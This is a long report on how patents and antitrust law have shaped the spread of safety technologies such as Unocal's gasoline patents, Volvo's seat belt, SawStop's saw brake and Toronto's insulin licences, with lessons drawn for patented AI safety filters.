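A jury set a royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon against six large refiners, and Unocal won a judgment of more than $90 million, according to *FTC turns back challenge on patent coverage* (2004), an article in IEEE Micro. Unocal offered licences at 1.2 to 3.4 cents a gallon to refiners that did not go to court. The FTC estimated that the 5.75-cent rate on all of California's summer gasoline would cost more than $500 million a year. Unocal's own economist had testified that drivers would bear 90 per cent of any royalty. Unocal had sold its West Coast refineries in 1997, so it had no refining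 business there to protect.

The FTC charged Unocal with gaining a monopoly by deceiving a regulator. It did not object to the price as such. It argued that without the deception, CARB would have written different rules, Unocal would have had to license on different terms, or both.

Oil & Gas Journal's *FTC: Unocal duped California regulators over RFG patent* reported that Unocal denied deceiving anyone and said CARB officials had testified that they were not misled. In a later brief, Unocal (2005) argued that the industry used "proprietary" to mean "confidential" and that CARB had shown no interest in patent rights. The argument has some force, because anyone can publish data and still patent an invention based on it. But CARB had a legal duty to consider costs, which would include a royalty of several cents a gallon.

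CARB could not have found the application by searching, because the patent office at the time kept applications secret until it granted them. Even under today's rule, which makes applications public after about 18 months, this one would have appeared only around June 1992, seven months after CARB adopted its standards. A regulator writing an AI safety rule would face the same delay, so it would have to ask each company advising it whether that company has pending applications.

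In November 2003 an FTC administrative judge dismissed the complaint. He relied on a 1961 doctrine that protects companies' freedom to lobby the government, as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rejects Unocal Charges* reported. According to the FTC's summary of the case, he also thought the patent questions lay outside the agency's jurisdiction. The commissioners overruled him in July 2004, and the case continued.

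The FTC's monopoly case against Unocal ended in a settlement in June 2005. Chevron wanted to buy Unocal for $18 billion, and the FTC cleared the purchase 4–0 after Chevron agreed not to enforce the gasoline patents, according to JURIST's *FTC settles monopoly complaint, clears way for $18B energy merger* (2005). Consumers' lawsuits against Unocal continued. *CARB Compliant Gasoline Cases II*, a page by Tycko & Zavareei, a law firm that represented the consumers, reports a $48 million settlement.

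The FTC therefore got what it wanted, in large part through luck, without any court deciding that Unocal had lied. Unocal expected the patents to earn at most $150 million a year, which was little to Chevron compared with the $18 billion it was paying for Unocal. Chevron was also one of the six refiners that had lost to Unocal at trial.

The FTC's later defeat in *Rambus v. FTC* (2008) suggests that the Unocal case might have been hard to win. The FTC had found that Rambus, a designer of memory chips, hid its patent plans from an industry group that was writing a standard. A federal appeals court set the finding aside because the FTC had not ruled out that the group, if it had known of them, would have chosen Rambus's technology anyway and only obtained a promise of reasonable royalties. The court held that deceiving people to charge them a higher price was not enough unless it also harmed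 competition. Under that ruling, the FTC would have needed to prove that CARB would have written different rules if Unocal had been honest.

### Dominant companies in Europe

European Union law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position in a market. Owning a patent does not by itself make a company dominant. A dominant company can break this law by charging an excessive price, whereas in the United States a lawful monopolist may generally charge what it likes. In *United Brands* (1978), which concerned a banana supplier, the EU's Court of Justice described an excessive price as one with no reasonable relation to the product's economic value. Authorities have seldom used this test against patent owners, partly because an invention's economic value is hard to measure.

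A dominant company can usually refuse to license its patents. The Court of Justice set out an exception in two copyright cases, *Magill* (1995) and *IMS Health* (2004). It applies when access is indispensable to competitors, the refusal blocks a new product that customers want and eliminates competition, and the owner has no good justification. The exception might cover the owner of a filter that every chatbot needed to be acceptable to customers, but it would not cover an owner whose competitors could use a slightly worse filter.

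Deceiving a public authority can also be an abuse. The European Commission fined AstraZeneca €60 million in 2005, partly for giving patent offices misleading information to extend protection for an ulcer drug. A lower court reduced the fine to €52.5 million, and the Court of Justice upheld the main findings in 2012.

*Huawei v. ZTE* (2015) deals with patents that a company must use to follow a technical standard. Huawei owned such a patent for the 4G mobile standard and had promised to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. When talks with ZTE failed, Huawei asked a German court for an injunction. The Court of Justice held that seeking one could be an abuse, and set out what each side must do:

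1. The owner tells the user which patent it infringes and how.
2. The user says that it is willing to take a licence on fair terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, including the royalty and how it is calculated.
4. The user accepts or promptly makes a fair counter-offer in writing. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the user provides security for payment.

An owner that follows the procedure can seek an injunction if the user stalls. The court did not set a fair royalty, and it assumed that Huawei was dominant. The ruling covers only standard-essential patents whose owners have promised to license them on fair terms. The procedure would not apply if a standards body adopted the start-up's filter without obtaining such a promise.

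### How governments override patents

A government can authorise the use of a patented invention without proving that the owner abused the patent. The Paris Convention, the main international patent treaty, lets countries grant compulsory licences to prevent abuses such as failure to use an invention. Applicants who complain of non-use must wait until at least three years after the grant, and the owner can defend itself by giving legitimate reasons. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, also allows compulsory licences on other grounds. The applicant must normally have tried to negotiate with the owner first, though a government can waive this requirement in an emergency. The owner must receive adequate payment.

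In 2012, India granted the drug maker Natco a compulsory licence to copy Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar for a 6 per cent royalty, because few Indian patients could get or afford the original. The patent controller did not need to find that Bayer had deceived anyone.

The United States has no general law of this kind, but it has several narrower powers.

| Power | What it allows | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
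| Compulsory licences under national laws, within the limits of TRIPS | Others may use the invention for payment | 't Hoen and colleagues (2018) counted 100 cases from 2001 to 2016 in which governments issued or considered such licences for medicines |
| Clean Air Act, section 308 | A court may order a licence to technology needed to meet certain federal emission standards | No known licence |
| Atomic Energy Act | Bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons; allowed compulsory licences to some older nuclear patents | The bar applies automatically; no known compulsory licence |
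| 28 U.S.C. § 1498 | The government and its contractors may use any patented invention, and the owner can sue only for compensation | Common in defence, rare for medicines since the 1960s |
| March-in rights under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 | An agency may force licences to inventions made with its funding | None in the first four decades, despite several petitions |

Section 308 is the closest American precedent for a licence to a mandatory safety technology. Congress passed it in 1970, the year after the Justice Department accused carmakers of jointly holding back smog controls. The Attorney General must certify that a company needs the patent to comply, that it cannot reasonably obtain a licence or use another method, and that competition may suffer. The refiners in California could not have used it against Unocal, because it does not cover state fuel rules. Unocal was also offering licences,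 though they were expensive.

A credible threat to use these powers can be enough, even without an order. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US health secretary suggested that the government might buy generic versions of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price. However, § 1498 covers only use by or for the government. It would let a federal agency put a patented filter in its own chatbot, but would not help a company that sells chatbots to the public.

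A government can also override patent rights for purposes unrelated to the invention. In August 2025, the Commerce Department told Harvard that it was starting the march-in process over the university's federally funded patents, during a much wider dispute between Harvard and the Trump administration.

American antitrust cases have opened far more patents to licensing than these statutes have. Settlements in the 1940s and 1950s made companies license tens of thousands of patents, which let economists measure how the licensing affected later inventions.

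### A test drawn from the cases

These rulings suggest asking whether a patent owner that seems to be exerting undue influence deceived the people who adopted its technology, colluded with competitors, or used the patent to control something outside its claims, and whether enforcing the patent would seriously harm the public. Deception, collusion and overreach are faults in the owner's conduct, and can make the patent unenforceable or lead to liability. Harm to the public usually affects only the remedy, so a blameless owner may receive payment instead of an injunction.

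A high royalty alone does not count as patent abuse in the United States. If a start-up charges a developer $5 million for a patented safety filter that the developer has already built in, when the developer would have paid at most $1 million before, economists call it hold-up, but US courts allow it if the start-up was honest. The start-up would face much more legal risk if it had assured a standards body that anyone could use the filter for free. A royalty can be high enough to keep a safety method out of use without any misconduct by the owner.

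Refusing to license is usually lawful as well, and under the 1988 statute it is not misuse. Courts have disagreed about whether a bad motive can make a refusal an antitrust violation. In a 1997 case against Kodak, one appeals court let a jury find that the company's stated reason for withholding patented parts was a pretext. In a case about Xerox three years later, the Federal Circuit declined to examine the patent owner's motive. Owners who agree with each other to refuse licenses face much greater legal risk, because their agreement is collusion.

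Conditional licences are harder to judge. In *General Talking Pictures* (1938), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner can limit a licence to certain uses of the invention. The licence in that case let a company make patented amplifiers for home radios but not for cinemas. By the same reasoning, the start-up could license its filter for customer-service chatbots but not for military systems.

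Requiring an outside audit of the whole chatbot goes beyond the patented filter, but the requirement would probably survive because courts generally look for harm to competition before they find misuse, and an audit does not stop anyone from competing. A ban on using other companies' filters would be much more vulnerable. In *National Lockwasher v. Garrett* (1943), an appeals court refused to enforce a patent on lock washers because the owner's licences kept licensees from using competing technology. A condition forbidding the licensee to train larger models falls between these two. The filter patent does not cover training, and the condition would hold back a competitor if the start-up sells its own chatbot.

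A sincere concern for safety might not make such a condition lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. AI companies that agreed to impose the same safety terms on every licensee would have to show how their agreement differs from the engineers' ban. A patent owner acting alone runs much less risk.

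### Challenging a patent at the patent office

All of these rules depend on the patent being valid, which is doubtful for many AI patents. Since 2012, a company accused of infringement has been able to challenge a patent through inter partes review, which is cheaper than a full trial. The challenger asks the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel claims because earlier patents or publications show they were not new or were obvious. Manatt's *New USPTO Director Continues IPR Shake-Up* explains that three of the board's judges used to decide whether to accept each petition. Inter partes review weakens owners who rely on the cost of a lawsuit to sell licences to doubtful patents.

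The USPTO has greatly narrowed the route for challenging patents before its Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB). In March 2025 its acting director began screening petitions for reasons to reject them regardless of their merits. In October her successor, John Squires, took over all decisions on whether to accept petitions. National Law Review's *PTAB Panels Regain Merits-Based Institution as Reexamination Filings Rise* (2026) reports that he was concerned that the judges appeared to have an interest in accepting cases, which affect their workload and credit. Squires (2025) wrote in an open letter that the patent system had to be "fair, predictable, and respected".

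Squires has turned away petitions because a jury had already upheld the patent. He also counts a patent's age against the challenger, which benefits patent owners who wait years before suing. Courts generally can't review these decisions, according to National Law Review's *6 Questions to Ask Before Filing an IPR Petition* (2026). In March 2026 he added two considerations, manufacturing in the United States and whether the challenger is a small business sued for infringement, according to Morgan Lewis' *USPTO's New Discretionary Factors for PTAB Proceedings Focus on US Manufacturing* (2026). The small-business factor could help a small AI developer.

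Companies responded by filing far fewer petitions. National Law Review counts 57 in the second quarter of 2026, 84 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and 97 in the third. In fiscal 2026 the office rejected 56 per cent of petitions before reaching their merits and accepted 77 per cent of those it considered on the merits. At those rates, about one petition in three would be accepted for review.

On 10 November 2026 Squires gave decisions on the merits back to panels of judges, effective 16 November, but kept the first screening for himself. By statute, the office cannot begin a review unless the challenger is reasonably likely to defeat at least one claim. Mayer Brown's *USPTO Returns Merits-Based Institution Decisions To The PTAB* (2026) reports that Squires's memo now requires judges to reject a petition unless it makes that showing for a "substantial majority" of the claims it challenges,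 a phrase the memo does not define, and to count evenly balanced arguments for the owner. So a company with a strong case against 8 of 20 challenged claims would satisfy the statute but probably still be turned away. Patent lawyers doubt that the change will alter the number of cases much, according to Kass's *Squires' PTAB Handover May Have Limited Effect On Filings* (2026).

A stricter rule is also pending. As proposed in October 2025, it would bar review of claims that another tribunal has already upheld, and of patents whose validity a court is likely to decide first. Challengers would also have to give up arguing elsewhere that the invention was old or obvious. The USPTO sent a final version to the White House for review on 22 July 2026 (Fish & Richardson, *USPTO's Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review*, 2026). The government had not issued it by mid-October, when the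 Innovation Alliance was urging the administration to do so (McDermott, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*, 2026).

The USPTO defends the rule as protection against repeated challenges that make even a sound patent unreliable. Many companies that are often sued over patents oppose it, while some patent-licensing businesses support it, according to Mondaq's *Stakeholders Spar Over USPTO Proposal To Limit AIA Reviews*.

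Many challengers have switched to ex parte reexamination, an older procedure in which the patent office reviews a patent again and the challenger has little role after filing the request. Requests reached a record 331 in the second quarter of 2026. Since April, patent owners have been able to submit up to 30 pages opposing a request before the office decides whether to reexamine the patent.

Neither procedure lets a challenger argue that a claim covers an abstract idea, probably the most common weakness of AI safety patents. A third procedure, post-grant review, allows that argument, but only in the first nine months after the patent issues. After that, a developer that receives a demand letter has to make the argument in court.

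## Case histories of patented safety devices

Courts largely let patent owners choose whether to give a safety device away, sell it, or keep competitors from using it. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free. While the US government was considering whether to require devices that protect fingers from saw blades, the American toolmaker SawStop sued a competitor over such a device. In the 1960s Detroit's carmakers shared their patents on pollution controls, and the US Justice Department accused them of doing so to delay the controls.

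### Volvo's seat belt

Few cars had seat belts when the engineer Nils Bohlin joined Volvo in the late 1950s. The usual belt had two anchor points and crossed either the hips or the chest. Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, connected a lap strap and a chest strap at a single point beside the hip. Volvo began fitting his belt in 1959.

Bohlin's was far from the first seat belt patent. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history from the German patent office (DPMA), mentions a four-point belt that Gustave-Désiré Leveau patented in France in 1903. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* reports that Sweden's patent office was unsure about Bohlin's application because another type of three-point belt already existed. The US office granted the patent to Volvo on 10 July 1962, nearly three years after Bohlin applied (Hanks,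 2016, *U.S. Patent issued for three-point seatbelt*). US patents then lasted 17 years from grant, so Volvo could have charged American carmakers until July 1979.

Volvo let other carmakers use its patented seatbelt for free, but accounts differ about when and how. Volvo Cars' *Safety* page describes the company as "waiving its patent rights". *Sixty years of Volvo's seatbelt patent* (Berg, 2022) calls it an "open patent" from the day of the American grant, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places the decision around 1963. These accounts could describe different legal acts. An owner can give up a patent for good, license it to everyone at no charge, or announce that it will not sue. A competitor relying on an announcement has to trust the owner's future managers as well as its present ones. Volvo seems to have kept its word.

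Free access to Bohlin's design was not enough to put it in most cars. The US government issued its first seat belt standard in February 1967, requiring belts in new cars from January 1968. American carmakers mostly complied with a lap belt and a separate shoulder strap. They switched to a single-buckle belt like Bohlin's only when the government required one on 1974 models, about a decade after his design became free to use.

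Lemelson-MIT partly credits Bohlin for the American law. In October 1967 he presented a study of 28,000 accidents, claiming that the belt reduced the risk of injury or death by as much as 75 per cent. The government had issued its first standard eight months earlier, so the study can only have influenced later rules. Belts also protect only people who wear them, and only about one in seven Americans did so in the early 1980s, before states began to require it.

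Volvo claims that waiving its seat belt patent saved over a million lives. That figure credits the waiver with nearly all the lives the belt saved, including those saved through laws that would have applied anyway. The waiver probably mattered most because of those laws, which would otherwise have let Volvo charge more for a licence, although carmakers could have chosen other belt designs. Volvo also benefited, since it still advertises its generosity more than sixty years later.

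### The smog case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce pollution from cars. The companies had agreed in 1953 to research the problem together, and they shared their patents through a cross-licence.

Sharing patents can weaken the incentive to invent. If a carmaker has to let its competitors use any pollution control it develops, it gains no lead over them by developing a better one. Time's *Autos* reported a further charge that the companies used the cross-licence to limit what they would pay outsiders for pollution-control patents. An outside inventor can normally seek competing offers, but when nearly all the buyers agree on a maximum price, the inventor has to accept it or find some other use for the invention.

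The Justice Department also alleged that the carmakers finally installed pollution controls only because outside companies had developed similar devices. Events in California gave this claim some support. State law required exhaust controls on new cars once the state had approved at least two devices, and in 1964 it approved four from outside companies. The carmakers had said they could not be ready before the 1967 models, but after the approvals they put their own systems on 1966 cars. The outside companies included W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, whose systems the carmakers rejected.

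The carmakers denied the charges. They said they had been cooperating to advance the technology, according to The Pop History Dig. Chrysler warned that the lawsuit would discourage joint work on pollution.

The parties settled through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept, so no court decided who was right. The decree, entered on 29 October 1969, barred the carmakers from exchanging confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). When the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California changed the decree in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), it noted that it had still heard no testimony and made no finding on any issue of fact.

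The settlement mattered to people who wanted compensation because, under American antitrust law, private plaintiffs can use a government victory at trial as evidence, but not a settlement reached before any testimony. New York City and others objected, but the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed the settlement. Private plaintiffs then had to prove the conspiracy themselves. In one of their cases, the carmakers argued that the court could only forbid future misconduct, which the settlement decree had already stopped (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1973).

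Few improvements in pollution control reached new cars between 1953 and 1969. Either a conspiracy or ordinary self-interest could explain this. The buyer of a cleaner car pays for the equipment, while everyone who breathes the air benefits, so carmakers might have moved slowly even if they had been competing fiercely. Nobody knows how much of the delay, if any, the cross-licence caused.

The allegations still identify a risk in patent pooling, which people often recommend for safety technology. If AI developers pooled their safety patents, each could adopt the others' methods cheaply but would have less reason to develop a better method than its competitors. The risk would be greater if they also agreed on when to introduce the methods or what to pay outside inventors.

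### SawStop's table saw brake

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a system that puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. A finger touching the blade changes the signal, which triggers a brake. The blade stops within milliseconds, and its momentum pulls it below the table. The user usually gets only a small cut, but has to replace the brake cartridge and usually the blade.

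Gass tried to license the system to the big toolmakers, but none of them adopted it, and each side has blamed the other ever since. SawStop, the company he founded, later sued several toolmakers, claiming that they had agreed in 2001 to boycott the invention. According to SawStop, they feared that if one company sold a safer saw, people injured by the others' saws would sue. An appeals court let the boycott claim proceed in 2015, but the case ended without a finding that any boycott had taken place.

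Toolmakers have accused SawStop of refusing to license its technology. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* quotes Stanley Black & Decker's claim that SawStop had turned down repeated requests from Grizzly, a smaller maker, since 2002. This could be true even if toolmakers had earlier turned SawStop down, since a company might reject an untested device in 2001 and want it once competitors were selling it.

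On 15 April 2003 Gass and his colleagues petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such protection on table saws. They also began making their own saws, which first reached American buyers in 2004. Unlike Unocal, which kept its patent application from California's regulator, they did not hide that they had invented the technology they wanted the government to require.

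Gass's theory that toolmakers feared lawsuits gained some support in court. In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw, after his lawyers argued that a safer design was available. An appeals court upheld the award the next year. Such liability gives toolmakers a reason to pay for a licence even when no safety rule requires the device, but it also makes them reluctant to admit that the device works.

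Underwriters Laboratories, which writes voluntary safety standards, held votes in 2015 and 2016 on adding a requirement for finger-detecting systems. Both proposals failed, although the CPSC's staff supported them.

### What the rule would have cost and saved

The CPSC took eight years to begin work on a rule and proposed one in 2017. Its revised proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), contains the most detailed estimates. The rule would have required a saw to cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into an artificial finger moving towards the blade at one metre per second. A cut that shallow should spare the nerves and arteries. Manufacturers could have used any technology that passed the test.

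The CPSC estimated that table saw blades caused about 49,000 injuries needing medical treatment in 2017, and that hospital emergency departments treated about 26,500 of them, including 2,800 amputations. It put the annual cost of all the injuries at $3.97 billion, or about $80,650 each. Pain and suffering, which it valued using jury awards, made up 69 per cent of the cost.

The agency estimated the rule's benefits by assuming that the technology would eliminate 90 per cent of these costs. The table compares the savings over the life of a saw with the cost of the rule, which includes replacement parts and the losses to people who would no longer buy a saw. Bench saws are the cheapest and most portable type and make up nearly four-fifths of sales. Contractor saws are larger, and cabinet saws are the heaviest.

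| Type of saw | Injury costs avoided per saw | Cost of the rule per saw |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | $3,153 | $338 to $1,210 |
| Contractor | $5,175 | $531 to $1,376 |
| Cabinet | $11,579 | $576 to $1,276 |

The agency's headline figure was a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. That is somewhat too high, because the calculation treats the technology as perfectly effective instead of applying the 90 per cent adjustment. With the adjustment, the range is roughly $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

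A larger uncertainty is how much injuries are reduced by the improved blade guards that the voluntary standard had required since 2010. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found that saws without these guards were about seven times as dangerous as saws with them. If the guards explain that difference, many injuries would disappear anyway as people replaced their old saws, and the rule's net benefit might be close to zero. The agency doubted this because emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries a year from 2010 to 2021, with no significant decline as the new guards spread. Safety-conscious people may also have been more likely to own the newer saws, which could explain part of the difference. The injury trend seems the better evidence, though the agency did not know whether people were using their saws more.

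CPSC expected the change to raise the price of the cheapest bench saws from about $130 to $400 or more. It predicted that annual sales would fall by 17 to 50 per cent. SawStop's cheapest model cost $900, although the company had said in 2012 that the safety system added about $58 to the cost of a saw. Toolmakers said the real expense was redesigning saws to withstand the brake, which they estimated would cost each company $2 million to $10 million. Gass said SawStop had spent about $700,000 on tooling for its first bench saw.

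These cost estimates exclude royalties, which CPSC treated as transfers rather than costs to society. But a royalty that raises prices can lead people to keep an old saw without a brake. Twenty years after Gass's petition, the agency admitted that it could not estimate what a licence would cost.

### SawStop's patents and its competitors

In 2015 Bosch introduced the REAXX, a saw that used a small explosive charge to drop the blade below the table. Firing the charge did not damage the blade, and one $100 cartridge lasted for two activations. In eleven pairs of tests by the CPSC's staff, the Bosch cut an average of 2.2 millimetres into the artificial finger and the SawStop 2.4. The difference is too small to show that Bosch's saw was safer, but it clearly worked.

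In July 2015 SawStop filed a complaint against Bosch with the US International Trade Commission (ITC), an agency that can block imports that infringe American patents. In January 2017 the ITC found that Bosch had infringed two of SawStop's patents and banned imports of the REAXX. Although the ITC cannot award damages, choosing it helped SawStop because it does not apply the *eBay* test for injunctions. It must consider the effect of an order on public health and welfare, but it has very rarely refused one for that reason. Nearly all table saws sold in the United States are made in Taiwan and China, so a ban on imports is almost as powerful as a ban on sales.

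Bosch and SawStop eventually reached an agreement, but Bosch never resumed selling the saw in the United States, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. ToolGuyd's *Table Saws Might Still Require SawStop-Like Safety Tech* reports that the patents Bosch had infringed have since expired. The saw left the market because of those patents, but they may not fully explain why Bosch hasn't brought it back.

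Toolmakers cited the Bosch case to argue that a safety rule would give SawStop a monopoly. The CPSC replied that its test did not favour any technology, and pointed to a new system that senses a hand before it reaches the blade, made by the Austrian manufacturer Felder. But Felder offered the system only on saws that cost more than $25,000. In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder for patent infringement too, which undermined the agency's best example of competition.

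The agency also proposed to give manufacturers three years to comply, so that they could develop alternatives or negotiate licences. It conceded that the necessary technology was "dominated by a single supplier". The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the federal government, predicted that most small makers of table saws would leave the market. Those that stayed would probably have paid royalties to a direct competitor.

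*Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, published by the Power Tool Institute, the toolmakers' trade association, argued that companies could not even test prototypes until the essential patents had expired. American law allows very little commercial research on another company's patented invention, but a company could develop prototypes in a country where SawStop had no patent. Bosch had also designed a working saw while the patents were in force.

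Stanley Black & Decker asked the CPSC to make SawStop promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms before any rule took effect. That would have solved much of the monopoly problem, but the CPSC said it had no power to license patents or control prices. It had no compulsory licensing provision like the one in the Clean Air Act. A law requiring AI developers to watermark their models' output could face the same problem if it gave the regulator no power over patents.

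### The 2024 offer and the end of the rule

The toolmakers identified one SawStop patent, number 9,724,840, as the main obstacle. The patent office issued it in August 2017, three months after the CPSC first proposed the rule. The CPSC's economists thought the rule would almost certainly lead most manufacturers to license this patent, according to Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public*.

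On 28 February 2024, SawStop (2024) offered to dedicate the patent to the public on the day a rule took effect. The condition made commercial sense. Without a rule, SawStop would keep its advantage over saws that lacked a brake. A rule would end that advantage but force SawStop's cheapest competitors to redesign their products and raise their prices.

In *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"* (2024), CPSC commissioners Feldman and Dziak were unimpressed by SawStop's offer, noting that it covered one of the company's more than 100 patents. The lawsuit against Felder, less than three months after the offer, strengthened their point. A binding promise to license every patent needed to meet the rule would have answered the toolmakers' objection much better.

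Gass no longer had a financial interest in the outcome. The German group TTS had bought SawStop in 2017, and in a 2019 comment reproduced in a forum thread, *Saw stop (USA)*, he wrote that he had given up all ownership of the company and its patents. He still wanted a rule, which makes it harder to dismiss his campaign as a way of selling licences, although he did stand to profit for its first fourteen years.

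In August 2025, after a change of leadership, the commission announced that it was dropping the rule. Peter Feldman, who had opposed the 2023 proposal, was by then acting chairman. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) criticises rules that reduce competition and favour foreign companies over American ones. The withdrawal became official on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025), and any future rule would need a new proposal. Consumer advocates quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* predicted more amputations.

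In a later list of its achievements, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) claimed to have prevented a monopoly by withdrawing a table saw rule that "would have mandated a single patented" technology. The proposal would have required saws to pass a test, not to use a particular technology, though many manufacturers might have needed SawStop's permission to pass it. The patents were probably not the deciding reason for the withdrawal, since the commission dropped five other proposals on the same day, including ones on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters, and its leaders objected to the cost of regulation in general.

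### What case histories cannot establish

These cases are good evidence of how a patent can affect a safety device. The SawStop records, for example, show how a company asked for a safety requirement and then blocked a competing product that could have met it. Anyone drafting a similar requirement can plan for this without knowing how often it happens.

Case histories can't show how often patents delay safety devices, because people write about unusual disputes and memorable acts of generosity. A company that licenses a safety device on ordinary terms attracts little attention, and an engineer who abandons an idea after finding someone else's patent may leave no public record. To estimate the frequency of delays, a researcher would have to follow a broad sample of patented devices, chosen without regard to what happened to them.

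Much of the evidence in a case history also comes from people with something to gain. Toolmakers told the CPSC that the technology could add up to $800 to the price of a bench saw, while SawStop predicted no more than $150. A trial might have tested such claims, but the smog case and the FTC's case against Unocal both ended in settlements.

It is even harder to know what would have happened without the patent. The toolmakers might have copied Gass's brake and put it on millions of saws, or they might have ignored it, as American carmakers largely ignored Volvo's free seat belt design until the government intervened. Without the prospect of a patent, Gass might never have developed the brake or found investors for a company to sell it.

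If several companies introduce cheap saws with finger detection soon after the last important SawStop patent expires, the patents were probably keeping them out of the market. If they do not, cost or weak demand more likely explains their absence. Bosch's failure to bring back the REAXX is only weak evidence for cost or demand, because other SawStop patents outlasted the two that the REAXX infringed.

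## Case histories of patents held to control how an invention is used

SawStop wanted toolmakers to build safer saws, but it also wanted to sell its own. Other patent owners have cared more about how people used an invention than about selling it. The University of Toronto used its insulin patents to control the drug's quality and price. During the Second World War, the US government secretly collected patents on atomic energy. Two American activists tried to patent part-human animals so that nobody could make them. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, forbids certain uses of its patented gene-editing technology.

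### Insulin

In January 1922, doctors in Toronto injected a dying diabetic with an extract of cattle pancreas, and he recovered. The extract, insulin, could keep diabetics alive but was dangerous if badly made. Drugs then often varied from batch to batch, and no country had an effective system for checking them.

The discoverers of insulin first wanted a patent only to stop anyone else from getting one. They told the University of Toronto in an April 1922 letter, which appears in the Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *The Manufacture of Insulin*, that anyone would be free to use their method once they published it. They transferred their rights to the university for one dollar. Frederick Banting, a surgeon, at first kept his name off the application because medical ethics discouraged patents. He added it later because leaving out a main inventor could have invalidated an American patent.

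The university soon wanted more than protection from other people's patents. Cassier and Sinding (2008), in *Patenting in the public interest*, describe the licences it offered to drug companies, which had to accept these terms:

- The university approved the company's scientists and inspected its plant before it sold any insulin.
- A university laboratory tested the company's batches.
- The university approved all advertising in advance.
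- If the two sides disagreed about the price, three auditors decided, and the company had to accept their decision or give up the licence.
- The company paid a royalty of 5 per cent and put its own insulin patents into a pool that the university controlled.

The university enforced these terms partly by choosing its licensees. It rejected several companies with inadequate laboratories, and it twice refused a Detroit company that sold a different pancreatic extract for diabetes. It also knew what a fair price was, because its own Connaught laboratories made insulin.

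The University of Toronto nearly lost control of insulin in the first year. In May 1922 it gave the American company Eli Lilly a one-year exclusive licence to work out how to make insulin on an industrial scale. The licence required Lilly to hand over its patents on any improvements for Canada and other countries the university chose, but not for the United States. That September Lilly applied for an American patent on a purer form of insulin and the process for making it. The university's patent adviser warned that the application, if granted as written, would give Lilly a monopoly on insulin in the United States, however it was made.

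The University of Toronto responded by supporting a rival application from a researcher in St Louis who had developed a similar process. Lilly eventually surrendered its application to the university. Cassier and Sinding think the company did not want to lose the university's scientific help or fight the admired discoverers of insulin in public. Lilly then proposed the patent pool so that no competitor with a better process could shut it out.

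Much of Toronto's power came from the breadth of its patent. *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)* reports that the US patent office at first refused the application because a German researcher, Georg Zuelzer, already held a patent on a pancreatic extract. The patent granted in October 1923 defined insulin largely by its effects on patients, so a company could not avoid the patent by changing the manufacturing process. A rival researcher objected that insulin was a product of nature, not an invention. No patent office or court accepted that argument then, but it would be much stronger today because the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that isolating a human gene does not make it patentable.

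In Britain, Toronto offered its patent to the Medical Research Council (MRC), a government body. The MRC doubted that the patent would survive a challenge but expected few companies to attack a public medical institution. The MRC also had know-how that manufacturers needed but could not get from the patent. By the spring of 1923 it had licensed six companies, and no British batch could go on sale until it passed the MRC's tests.

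The MRC and the university disagreed about royalties. In 1924 the MRC offered Toronto the North American rights to a British process on condition that the university charge no royalty for it. The MRC thought the only good reason to patent a medicine was to control its manufacture and sale. Toronto replied that its royalty covered tests it did for free, while British companies had to pay for theirs. Some of the money also went to medical research. Because the royalty helped pay for testing, it is hard to classify as either profit or control.

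The licences seem to have worked well as quality control. When Congress required government testing of insulin in 1941, the law made special provision for the university's existing tests. Henry Dale of the MRC said that in Denmark, where nobody could patent insulin, a profit-driven company hindered the local insulin committee's work. His comparison favours patents, but it covers only one country, and he had helped set up the British scheme.

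Toronto was less successful in promoting competition. It refused to extend Lilly's exclusive licence, but Lilly's year of exclusive access to the technology gave it a lasting lead. The university's power also ended with its basic patents. In 1942 Lilly stopped sending it samples, explaining that the patents had expired. Beran, Gale and Yudkin report in *The insulin market reaches 100* (2022) that up to 60 per cent of people who use insulin still lack secure access to an affordable supply.

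### Secret patents on the atom

The physicist Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, years before anyone produced one. In a 2014 interview with MIRI, an AI safety research institute, the historian Alex Wellerstein said that physicists of Szilard's generation had begun to see patents as a way to control their work. Because patents are normally public, Szilard assigned his to the British Admiralty in 1936, which allowed the government to keep it secret.

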